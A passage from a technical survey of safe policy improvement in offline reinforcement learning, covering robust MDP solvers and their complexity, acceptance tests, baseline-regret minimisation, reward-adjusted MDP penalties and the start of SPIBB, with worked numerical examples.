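| Inventory, equal weights | 500 | 583 s | 0.36 s |
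| Inventory, unequal weights | 500 | 440 s | 21 s |
| Inventory, equal weights | 1,000 | over 10,000 s | 20 s |
| Inventory, unequal weights | 1,000 | 4,071 s | 109 s |
| Cart-pole, equal weights | 4,000 | 23 s | 1.9 s |

### Fewer sweeps, and exact solutions

Value iteration is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 0.995$, as in these experiments, reducing the error to 1% of its initial size can take about 920 sweeps. Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds, but each round requires solving an MDP to find the current policy's worst-case value. Stopping that evaluation early saves time, but it is risky in a robust problem because the agent maximises while the adversary minimises, and some natural shortcuts cycle forever.

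The partial policy iteration of Ho and colleagues evaluates early policies roughly and later ones more and more precisely. They proved that if the permitted error shrinks faster than by a factor of $\gamma$ per round, the method converges at least as fast as value iteration, up to a constant. On the 1,000-state inventory problem with unequal weights, it took 6.9 seconds, compared with 394 for value iteration using the same fast inner step. With equal weights, it took 0.59 seconds and value iteration took 8.65, but an older method that runs a fixed number of evaluation sweeps took 0.23.

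Ho and colleagues also solve $s$-rectangular problems, where the adversary sees the state but has to choose before seeing the action. This weakens the adversary and often makes the plan less pessimistic, but the best policy may have to randomise. The $s$-rectangular version of the 1,000-state problem with unequal weights took 163 seconds.

These methods approximate the solution to any desired accuracy, but it was unclear until 2026 how hard it is to compute the solution exactly. For ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, Ye gave a strongly polynomial algorithm in 2011, which means the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. Petrik and colleagues believed such an algorithm was already known for L1-robust MDPs, citing a result about two-player games.

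In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this kind of argument. Translating a robust MDP into such a game gives the adversary one action for every corner of each uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. They proved the result directly for $L_\infty$ balls, which limit the error in each probability separately.

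A few months later, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof for L1 balls in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*. Their worst-case bound on the rounds needed to evaluate one policy grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of states. In practice, policy iteration needed far fewer rounds, staying in the low double digits on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states. They also showed that exact solutions are harder to find with L2 balls. The task is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm as of May 2026. This difficulty matters little for planning from data, where an approximate solution is enough.

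### The acceptance test

The robust plan has the best guarantee of any policy, but it can still be worse than the baseline. In the running example at $\delta=0.1$, m has the highest guaranteed success rate (0.515, against 0.499 for u), so the robust plan is to play m, which improves on the baseline. Requiring more confidence, with $\delta=0.01$, makes the balls larger and lowers the guarantees for u and m to 0.474 and 0.469. The plan then switches to u, whose true success rate of 0.60 is slightly below the baseline's 0.607.

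An acceptance test rules this out. In the version that Petrik and colleagues analyse, the learner computes the robust plan $\pi_0$ and deploys it only if

$$\min_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_0,M) \;>\; \max_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_b,M).$$

Otherwise it keeps the baseline. The right-hand side is the baseline's highest plausible value. The same inner step computes this value by moving probability in the opposite direction, from the worst next states to the best.

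The proof of safety is short. Suppose $\Xi$ contains the true environment $M^*$. If $\pi_0$ passes the test, then

$$\rho(\pi_0,M^*) \;\ge\; \min_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_0,M) \;>\; \max_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_b,M) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b,M^*).$$

If it fails, the learner returns the baseline. In both cases, the returned policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever $\Xi$ contains $M^*$, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method therefore satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement with $\zeta=0$.

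The proof relies on only one random event, that the set contains the true model. When this event occurs, the result holds for all policies at once, so the learner can use the same data to choose $\pi_0$ and to test it.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the truly optimal policy. The bound has the same factor, $2\gamma R_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, as their bound for Basic RL, but here it multiplies the sum of two average radii instead of the largest error of any pair. One average weights pairs by how often the optimal policy visits them, and the other by how often the baseline does, so poor data on pairs that neither policy visits does not weaken the bound.

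### Why the test rejects good policies

In the running example at $\delta=0.1$, the robust plan guarantees 0.515. The baseline's highest plausible value is

$$0.76\times0.701 + 0.22\times0.885 + 0.02\times1 \approx 0.75.$$

The test fails by a wide margin, so the learner keeps the baseline even though m is better. Part of the problem is that the comparison assumes two different success rates for m, which cannot both be true. It uses 0.515 when the new policy plays m and 0.885 when the baseline plays it, which happens 22% of the time.

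Petrik and colleagues built an example with two decision states to show how extreme this can be. In the first state, the outcome of the baseline's action is known precisely, but another action would earn 1 more. In the second, the baseline already takes the best action, but its outcome is uncertain and could be worth 10 or −10.

| Outcome in the uncertain state | Optimal policy | Baseline | Difference |
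|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | −9 | −10 | 1 |

The optimal policy is better by 1 in every plausible model, so switching to it carries no risk. But the test compares its worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, +10, and rejects it. The baseline would also fail the test against itself, since −10 is less than 10. If the uncertain outcome is worth $L$ or $-L$, the test rejects every gain up to $2L$ in the first state, so it can reject arbitrarily large improvements.

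Chow and colleagues proposed an earlier, less strict version of the test. They assume that the baseline's true return is known, because a company usually has a long record of how its current policy performs, and require the robust plan's guarantee to exceed that return. In the two-state example, the test accepts the optimal policy, whose guarantee is −9, if the baseline's return is −10, but still rejects it if the return is 10. A return of 10 would show that the uncertain outcome is favourable, but the test does not use this information to narrow the set of models.

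In the running example, m's guarantee of 0.515 is also below the baseline's true value of 0.607. If the recorded success rates didn't change as data accumulated, m would pass this version of the test with about four times as many observations of each action. It would need about 18 times as many to pass the stricter test against the baseline's highest plausible value.

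## Maximising the guaranteed improvement over the baseline

The acceptance test rejects good policies because it judges the new policy in its worst model and the baseline in its best. Petrik and colleagues proposed judging both in the same model and choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement:

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{M\in\Xi}\,\big[\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big].$$

The new policy's shortfall against the baseline is the bracket with its sign reversed. Maximising the guaranteed improvement therefore minimises the largest shortfall over the set, which is called the robust baseline regret.

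The solution is safe without any test. The baseline is one of the candidates, and its improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the best candidate's worst-case improvement is at least zero. If $\Xi$ contains the true environment $M^*$, then

$$\rho(\pi_S,M^*)-\rho(\pi_b,M^*)\;\ge\;\min_{M\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi_S,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

This happens with probability at least $1-\delta$, which gives safe policy improvement with $\zeta=0$.

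In the two-state example, the uncertain outcome of 10 or −10 cancels in the subtraction, so the method accepts the policy that the acceptance test rejected. Every policy that passes the test also has a positive guaranteed improvement, because

$$\min_{M\in\Xi}\big[\rho(\pi,M)-\rho(\pi_b,M)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,M)-\max_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_b,M),$$

but the reverse does not hold. Oddly, the bound that Petrik and colleagues prove on the loss against the truly optimal policy is identical for the two methods, so the bound does not show this advantage.

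### The three-action example again

The exact problem is easy to solve when there is only one state. Moving probability from one action to another guarantees a gain only if the second action's lowest plausible success rate exceeds the first action's highest. At $\delta=0.1$, the intervals are 0.50–0.70 for u, 0.52–0.88 for m and 0.03–1 for r. All three overlap, so no move guarantees a gain and the method keeps the baseline.

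It does come closer to accepting m. In the worst model for a switch to m, the improvement is

$$0.78\times0.515-0.76\times0.701-0.02\times1\approx-0.15,$$

whereas the acceptance test saw a gap of −0.23. The 22% of the time when the baseline already plays m now cancels. If the recorded rates stayed the same, the method would need about 8 times as many observations to move u's share to m, compared with 18 times for the acceptance test. Even then it would leave r at 2%, because r might still be better than m.

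*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same kind of rule for one-step treatment decisions where, because of hidden factors, each treatment's effect is known only to lie within an interval. The rule with the best guaranteed improvement keeps the baseline's decision wherever that interval contains zero.

### A gain that only a random policy can guarantee

Ordinary robust planning with a rectangular set always has a deterministic solution. Petrik and colleagues show that this can fail when the objective is improvement over a baseline. Their example has two plausible models and two possible first actions. The baseline takes the first of these actions and then makes a poor choice. Correcting that choice raises the return in model 1 but makes no difference in model 2.

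| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action, later choice corrected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Even mix of the two actions | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic policy gains 1 in one model and nothing in the other, so its guaranteed improvement is zero. A policy that takes the first action with probability $q$, and makes the corrected choice afterwards, gains $q$ in model 1 and $1-q$ in model 2. Its guaranteed improvement is largest at $q=1/2$, where it equals $1/2$. Therefore, no constant multiple of the best deterministic guarantee bounds the best randomised one.

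The table also shows that guaranteed improvement and guaranteed return are different goals. The second action guarantees a return of 2, while the mix guarantees only 1.5. A user who cares about the worst-case return should prefer the second action, although it might turn out no better than the baseline.

### Why the worst model is hard to find

For a fixed new policy, the adversary now chooses transition probabilities to lower that policy's return and raise the baseline's. Where both policies take the same action in the same state, the same next-state distribution affects both returns. The most damaging distribution depends on what each policy does afterwards and how often each reaches that state, so the adversary can no longer choose distributions separately for each state.

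Petrik and colleagues used this conflict to encode satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", all of which must hold. A cleaner version of the construction comes from Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. In outline, it works as follows:

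1. The adversary's choices of transitions represent truth values. Each appearance of a variable has its own copy, so the adversary could cheat by making $x_1$ true in one clause and false in another.
2. The baseline goes through the clauses in order and earns 1 if every clause contains a true alternative.
3. The new policy picks one of the $n$ variables at random and loses 1 if all copies of that variable agree.
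4. Both policies read the same copies, so the adversary cannot show them different answers.

The new policy's shortfall reaches 2 only if every clause holds and all copies of each variable agree, which is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If it is not, the adversary must violate a clause or give copies of some variable different values, and the shortfall is at most $2-1/n$. An efficient method for computing the worst-case shortfall would therefore decide satisfiability efficiently.

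According to Engelen, Junges and colleagues, the 2016 proof that comparing two fixed policies is hard held only under a restrictive condition on the policies, which their own proof removes. The 2016 argument that choosing the best policy is also hard looks incomplete for rectangular sets. It relies on the new policy and the baseline taking different actions in every state, and a rectangular set would let the adversary treat those actions separately. Engelen, Junges and colleagues do prove that choosing is hard in a closely related problem, which measures regret against the best policy for each model instead of against the baseline.

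They also found a difficulty that ordinary robust planning does not have. Suppose a single attempt fails with unknown probability $x$, anywhere between 0 and 1. The baseline tries again after each failure, and the new policy gives up. At $\gamma=0.5$, with a success worth 2 one step later, the new policy's shortfall is

$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4}-(1-x)=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

Trying again makes no difference if attempts never fail or always fail, so the shortfall is zero at both extremes. It peaks at about 0.07 when $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.54$. An algorithm that checked only the extreme models would wrongly conclude that the new policy is never worse. When no shared uncertain action lies on a loop like this one, the worst model is always an extreme one, but there can be exponentially many extreme models to check.

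If the two policies share no uncertain state-action pair, the adversary can minimise the new policy's return and maximise the baseline's separately, in polynomial time. If the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, even choosing the best policy is tractable. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best, and an ordinary robust MDP solver can find that policy.

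### An approximation that trusts the baseline's own transitions

Petrik and colleagues turned this last case into a practical algorithm. For a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, it has two steps:

1. Set the radius $e(s,a)$ to zero for the action that the baseline takes in each state, and leave all other radii unchanged.
2. Solve the robust MDP for the resulting uncertainty set.

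The baseline's value is now a single number, and every departure from the baseline has to beat that value in the worst case. The new policy therefore tends to depart from the baseline only where the alternatives are well understood. In the two-state example, the new policy is optimal.

Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the baseline's errors. The baseline often produced the data, so the data may contain many observations of its actions. Errors in its transitions also tend to affect both policies in the same way, so they largely cancel in the difference.

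Neither reason preserves the guarantee, because the reduced set may exclude the true model. If the baseline always plays u and the records are the same as before, the algorithm treats u's success rate as exactly 0.60 and keeps u, since m guarantees only 0.515. With about 3.4 times as much data and unchanged rates, m's guarantee would pass 0.60 and the algorithm would switch, whereas the exact method would need about 8 times as much. If u's true rate were higher than its estimate, the earlier switch could be a mistake. In a one-step problem like this one, the loss is at most half of u's radius if the original set contains the true model, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

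### The 2016 experiments

Petrik and colleagues compared Basic RL, the reward-adjusted MDP, the robust plan with its acceptance test, and the approximate regret algorithm on two problems.

The first problem is a grid of 36 states that models customers of an online service. Its 12 columns are stages of the interaction, and its 3 rows are customer states such as satisfaction. Four actions are meant to move the customer left, right, up or down. Rewards depend only on the column, and the three most profitable columns lie beyond three that lose money. Attempts to move left or right fail with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and a failure sends the customer to a random column. The baseline is the best policy that ignores the row, which leaves obvious room for improvement.

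The results are averages over 40 runs, plotted against the number of recorded transitions. With few samples, the regret algorithm was significantly better than the other three methods, and Basic RL could be significantly worse than the baseline. The size of the radius helps to explain this, because with 36 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.1$, the standard formula excludes no model for a state-action pair until that pair has 17 observations. The two methods with acceptance tests also accept a new policy only if it beats an optimistic estimate of the baseline's performance.

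In this experiment, however, a uniformly random policy collected the data, so the baseline's actions were observed no more often than the others. The first reason for trusting the baseline's actions therefore does not apply here.

The second problem is energy arbitrage, buying electricity when it is cheap, storing it in a battery and selling it when it is expensive. The state is the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the current price, and the battery wears out with use. The baseline comes from a simplified version of the problem with 3 price levels instead of 10. Low prices appear more often in the data than high ones, so the uncertainty varies considerably between states. The regret algorithm did best in most cases, averaged over 5 runs.

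Trading does not affect prices in this model, but the algorithm, applied literally, treats the next price as known after the baseline's action and uncertain after any other. This describes the market inconsistently, but it discourages departures from the baseline at prices with few observations, which is probably why the algorithm works.

These experiments are better evidence of average performance than of safety. If a method did worse than the baseline in 5% of runs, there would be a 77% chance of seeing no failures in five runs. Forty runs would typically include one or two failures, but averaging the results could easily hide them.

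### Three objections from the SPIBB paper

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their benchmarks and gave three reasons. The most serious is that the algorithm reduces to Basic RL when the baseline gives every action some probability, as all of their baselines did. The algorithm sets the error to zero on the baseline's actions, which in this case removes every radius. In the running example, the baseline plays r 2% of the time, so the algorithm treats the estimate from the four trials of r as exact and picks r, as Basic RL does.

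This objection seems decisive for most batch problems. Setting the error to zero only on the baseline's most frequent action would not help, because the baseline's return would again vary between models and the problem would no longer reduce to a robust MDP. A deterministic baseline avoids the collapse, but the data it generates cover only the actions it chose. The algorithm therefore needs a deterministic baseline and either data from another source, as in the grid problem, or known dynamics, as in the battery problem.

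Their second objection is that the algorithm needs so much computation that its safety is hard to measure except on simple tasks. The objection is fair for the exact problem but weak against the approximation, which requires solving only one robust MDP. Laroche and colleagues included a robust MDP solver in the same benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues have since made such solvers faster.

Laroche and colleagues' third objection is that the algorithm needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test always failed in their experiments. The criticism is correct, because Petrik and colleagues' published algorithm has no such test and therefore no guarantee. But it is a poor reason for leaving the algorithm out, because the tests for the robust plan and the reward-adjusted MDP also always failed, and Laroche and colleagues reported those methods' results anyway. The first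 objection would have been enough, since the algorithm would have duplicated Basic RL on their problems.

### Later solvers

The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, studied an agent that learns from a demonstrator whose goals it must infer, with the demonstrator as the baseline. A policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the expected discounted number of visits times the reward. If the transitions are known, the adversary cannot change these visit counts, so the improvement over the baseline is linear in the counts.

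Brown and colleagues draw many plausible reward functions from a posterior and maximise the CVaR, across those draws, of the improvement over the baseline. This is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, and it needs no rectangular set. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a later version that uses gradients, explains that the agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure which states are good and departs from the demonstrator where it is confident.

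*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) comes closest to an exact solver for uncertain transitions, but it minimises worst-case regret against the best policy for each model rather than against the baseline. The paper shows that its dynamic programming algorithm is exact when the uncertainties are independent. The later hardness result for this objective with rectangular sets implies that either the algorithm must sometimes be slow or the two problems differ in their details. A policy with low regret against the optimum can still be worse than a good baseline, so this objective does not provide safe policy improvement by itself.

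Engelen, Junges and colleagues divide the uncertainty set into cells, compute a policy for each cell and keep a small, varied selection instead of committing to one policy. In a simulated data centre with 330 states and returns of up to 2,080, the largest regret they found fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten, assuming that the best member of the selection is always used. Identifying that member takes trials in the real environment, which the batch setting does not allow. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the 2016 objective and approximate its solution by training a model to make the new policy look as bad as possible relative to a reference policy.

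## Penalising rarely tried actions: the reward-adjusted MDP

Robust planning and regret minimisation both search for a worst model. Chow and colleagues proposed a cheaper kind of caution in 2015, and Petrik and colleagues described it again in the appendix of their 2016 paper. It keeps the estimated transition probabilities and lowers the reward of each state-action pair in proportion to its radius:

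$$\tilde R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(s,a).$$

The estimated model with these rewards is the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which we write as $\tilde M$. The learner plans in it as if it were exact.

### Where the penalty comes from

The size of the penalty comes from a bound on how much a policy's value can change when the transition probabilities change. Take a policy that plays action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\hat V$ be its value in the estimated model and $V$ its value in some other model $P$ with the same rewards. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

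$$\hat V(s)-V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big[\hat V(s')-V(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

The second sum is the error this step adds. If $P$ lies in the uncertainty set, the probabilities differ by at most $e(s,a)$ in total, and every value is at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value. The step therefore adds an error of at most $\frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma}e(s,a)$, which equals the penalty.

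The first sum is the same difference one step later, averaged over the next states of the estimated model. Expanding it repeatedly adds one such discounted error for every future step. The policy's values in the two models therefore differ by at most its expected discounted sum of penalties in the estimated model.

The penalties are large. At $\gamma=0.95$, each penalty is the radius multiplied by 19 times the largest reward. In the 25-state grid, even a state-action pair with 4,850 observations has a radius of about 0.1, so its penalty is about 1.9 times the largest reward.

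### Why the full version is safe

The argument holds for every model in the set $\Xi$, including the worst one for the policy. Subtracting all the penalties therefore gives a lower bound on the robust value:

$$\rho(\pi,\tilde M)\;\le\;\min_{M\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,M).$$

Petrik and colleagues apply the robust plan's acceptance test to the best policy $\pi_0$ of the reward-adjusted MDP, but use the policy's penalised value instead of its worst-case return. The penalised value never exceeds the worst-case return, so any policy that passes this test also passes the original one, and the earlier safety proof applies. The full method is therefore safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ and $\zeta=0$. The 2015 version uses the less strict test against the baseline's true return.

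Petrik and colleagues also state the same bound for RaMDP as for the robust plan on the loss relative to the truly optimal policy. The printed proof has a gap because it assumes the penalised values are at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute size, but penalties can push them far below $-R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The bound still holds if we count the optimal policy's visits in the estimated model instead of the true environment. The safety result is unaffected because it follows from the lower bound above.

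### What the shortcut gives up

RaMDP is more conservative than robust planning because the penalty does not depend on the values of the states that an action can lead to. The penalty is set as if an error could move probability from a state with the best conceivable return to one with the worst. Petrik and colleagues point out that this is rarely possible.

In the earlier example with three next states, worth 10, 6 and 0, an adversary with a radius of 0.4 could lower the expected value by 2. The penalty is 4 before discounting, even if 10 is the highest return anywhere in the problem. With a radius of 1.6, the adversary has already moved all the probability to the worst state, for a loss of 6.8, while the penalty has grown to 16.

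The total penalty can also exceed the largest possible difference between two returns. At $\gamma=0.95$, a policy that visits a state-action pair of radius 2 at every step accumulates penalties of 760 times the largest reward, but two returns can differ by at most 40 times that reward.

If we treat success and failure in the running example as next states worth 1 and 0, without discounting, each penalty equals the radius. The penalised values are 0.40 for u, 0.33 for m and −0.68 for r, so RaMDP picks u, whereas the robust plan picks m. But 0.40 is far below the baseline's highest plausible value of 0.75, so the acceptance test fails and the learner keeps the baseline.

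An easy way to reduce this conservatism is to replace the largest absolute state value in the bound with half the gap between the highest and lowest state values. This works because adding a constant to every state's value does not change the effect of moving probability between states. The replacement halves the penalty when rewards are never negative. In the running example, m's penalised value rises to 0.515, the same as its robust guarantee, and m is now chosen.

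RaMDP is conservative, but it needs only an ordinary MDP solver. Chow and colleagues give the running time of ordinary value iteration as order $|A||S|^2/(1-\gamma)$, and that of the robust version as order $|A||S|^3\log|S|/(1-\gamma)$. The sorting procedure for L1 balls reduces the difference to a factor of about $\log|S|$ per sweep, so speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer RaMDP. Simplicity is still a strong reason, because a user can subtract the penalties from the rewards in the dataset and then run almost any reinforcement learning algorithm on it.

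### The tuned version

Laroche and colleagues wanted to include RaMDP in their benchmarks, where the learner has to estimate the rewards too. An error of up to $e(s,a)R_{max}$ in the reward adds to the penalty, and the sum simplifies to $\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}e(s,a)$. Written out with their radius, the adjusted reward is

$$\hat R(s,a)-\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}.$$

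For their 25-state gridworld with $\delta=0.1$, they give this penalty as $100/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. The formula gives about $141/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. The 100 comes from leaving out the 2 in front of $1/N(s,a)$.

Either number is far too large for this problem. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so no return can exceed 1, but the penalty for a pair with 10,000 observations would still be 1.4 at every step. With penalties this large, the goal hardly affects the plan, which mainly favours pairs with many observations. Some of the excess comes from using $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)=20$ as the largest return, and replacing it with the true limit of 1 would reduce the numerator to about 14.

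Laroche and colleagues replaced the numerator with a free constant, the penalty weight $\kappa$:

$$\tilde R(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}.$$

The best of 21 penalty coefficients tried, from 0.0001 to 100, was 0.003, about 1/47,000 of the value the formula requires. The acceptance test was also dropped because it always failed.

These changes explain a contradiction in the literature. Simão and colleagues write that the 2016 paper proposed RaMDP "without theoretical grounding", and describe a penalty of one over the square root of the count. This description fits only the tuned version, since the 2016 paper's appendix and the 2015 report both prove the full version safe. With $\kappa=0.003$, the tuned version's penalised value is no longer a lower bound on the true value, so restoring the acceptance test would not restore the safety guarantee.

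### Why κ is hard to set

The weight $\kappa$ has the same units as the reward. If a company records its profits in cents instead of euros, every reward becomes 100 times larger, and $\kappa$ has to grow by the same factor to give the same policy. The confidence parameter $\delta$ is a probability, so it doesn't need to be rescaled. The right $\kappa$ also depends on how much return can be gained or lost and how the counts vary between actions.

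The running example shows how the choice changes with $\kappa$:

| Penalty | u | m | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Basic RL) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | r |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 | r |
| κ = 1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.25 | m |
| κ = 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.25 | u |
| Full penalty (κ ≈ 2.86) | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.68 | u |

RaMDP chooses r when $\kappa$ is below about 0.14, m when $\kappa$ is between about 0.14 and 1.7, and u when $\kappa$ is larger. If a success gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, these thresholds would rise to about 14 and 171, and RaMDP with $\kappa=1$ would choose r instead of m.

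A well-chosen $\kappa$ helps considerably. If we redraw the outcomes many times with the counts fixed, the reward-adjusted MDP with $\kappa=1$ selects r in about 0.2% of the redraws, compared with 17% for Basic RL. The 1%-CVaR rises from 0.40 to about 0.56. This is still below the baseline's 0.607, partly because r is still selected occasionally and partly because always playing u is slightly worse than the baseline.

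We can tell that 1 is a good value only because we know the true rates. Laroche and colleagues could similarly judge values by measuring how every learned policy performed in the simulated environment, which a batch learner cannot do.

In the gridworld, the useful range of $\kappa$ was very narrow. At 0.002 or less, RaMDP behaved almost like Basic RL. At 0.004 or more, it learned policies that stayed away from the goal. Even at 0.003, it was not safe on very small datasets.

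The formula does not fully explain such a sharp change. The penalty for a pair with at least one record is at most $\kappa$, so at $\gamma=0.95$ the penalties lower a return by at most $20\kappa$, or 0.08 at $\kappa=0.004$. The baseline's return is 0.4 and a policy that never reaches the goal earns nothing, so a planner using exactly the published penalty should still go to the goal. The change between 0.003 and 0.004 probably depends on an implementation detail, such as how pairs with no records are treated. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, settled on $\kappa=0.05$ for randomly generated MDPs with the same discount factor and a goal reward of 1, which also suggests that the range in the gridworld is not typical.

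### Penalties without reward units

Scholl and colleagues also tested two methods that lower the value of uncertain actions without a constant in units of reward. DUIPI, by Schneegass and colleagues, estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts $\xi$ standard deviations from that value. The standard deviation already has units of reward, so $\xi$ is a pure number. If the errors are roughly normal, $\xi=1.64$ gives a lower bound that holds with about 95% probability for a single action value.

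DUIPI starts from the uncertainty in each transition probability and reward, and updates the variances along with the values at every sweep. It ignores correlations between state-action pairs to save time. It uses a Bayesian prior for the transition probabilities, which gives even an untried action an estimated value. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI sometimes chose untried actions, and that prohibiting them wherever possible greatly improved its performance.

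With a uniform prior in the running example, DUIPI picks m for every $\xi$ from 0 to about 4. It is less sensitive than RaMDP here partly because the prior already puts r's estimate below m's.

The other method, R-MIN, assigns the lowest possible return to any pair with no more than a chosen number of records. It reverses R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that assigns the highest possible return to such pairs so that the agent will try them. R-MIN applies the low value at every sweep, so pairs that are likely to lead to rarely recorded ones lose value too. The threshold is a count and has no units of reward, but R-MIN treats all pairs above it as equally reliable. Scholl and colleagues tuned the threshold to 3 in both of their benchmarks. In the running example, r has four trials, just above this threshold, so R-MIN would pick r.

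### What later theory proves

The full RaMDP penalty is large partly because the radius covers errors in the whole next-state distribution. Later work on tabular problems, which have finite sets of states and actions, analysed penalties designed for the value estimates instead. It also measured success differently, by how close the learned policy comes to the optimal one.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied value iteration with a lower confidence bound (VI-LCB), which subtracts a count-based penalty from the estimated action values at each sweep. Their results depend on how well the data cover the optimal policy, which they measure with a coefficient $C^*$. This is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. It equals 1 if the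 optimal policy produced the data, and is infinite if the optimal policy visits a pair that is missing from the data.

With $n$ recorded transitions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss against the optimal policy is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5\,n}}.$$

Unlike the bound for Basic RL, this bound requires good data only on the pairs that the optimal policy visits. When $C^*$ is almost exactly 1, VI-LCB's loss shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$, as in imitation learning from an expert.

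Such caution is not always best, even in theory. For a single decision among several actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the optimal action makes up more than half of the data, choosing the most common action has an error that shrinks exponentially with $n$. No single setting of the penalty achieves the best rate both in this case and when the optimal action is less common. In the running example, the baseline plays the best action, m, 22% of the time, so $C^*\approx4.5$. Penalising is the right approach here, and choosing the most common action, u, would be wrong.

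Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, improved the dependence on $\gamma$ by using Bernstein-style penalties, which are smaller where the value of the next state varies little. The number of transitions needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return falls to the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

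Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Some earlier, more complicated methods reached the same rate, but only on very large datasets.

At $\gamma=0.95$, the improvement is a factor of 400. With 25 states, $C^*=2$, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, the older expression gives 160 million transitions and the newer one 400,000. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is more informative than the individual numbers.

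A guarantee of this kind, like low regret against the optimum, does not by itself provide safe policy improvement, and it is weak if the data barely cover the optimal policy. However, Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their analysis also works with other comparison policies. The baseline is a natural choice here because it produced the data, so its coverage coefficient is close to 1.

For RaMDP with the full penalty, a short argument gives a guarantee against the baseline without the acceptance test. Let $B$ be the baseline's expected discounted sum of penalties in the estimated model. The baseline's penalised value is at most $2B$ below its true value, once for the penalties themselves and once for the possible error in the estimate. The learned policy has the highest penalised value of all policies, and its true value is at least as high. If $\Xi$ contains the true environment, then

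$$\rho(\pi_0,M^*)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_0,\tilde M)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,\tilde M)\;\ge\;\rho(\pi_b,M^*)-2B.$$

This is safe policy improvement with $\zeta=2B$. Actions that the baseline rarely takes contribute little to $B$, because each penalty is weighted by how often the baseline incurs it. But $B$ can still be large. In the running example it is 0.26, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.53 from a baseline whose value is 0.607.

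## Keeping the baseline where the data are thin: SPIBB

A penalty lowers the value of a rarely tried action but lets the planner choose any policy. SPIBB instead restricts the choice of policy and leaves the estimated values unchanged. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to sort the methods into two classes.

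Laroche and colleagues started from a compromise between Basic RL and robust planning. They wanted the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, among those that are nearly as good as the baseline in every plausible model:

$$\max_\pi\, \rho(\pi,\hat M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi,M)\ge\rho(\pi_b,M)-\zeta\ \text{ for all } M\in\Xi.$$

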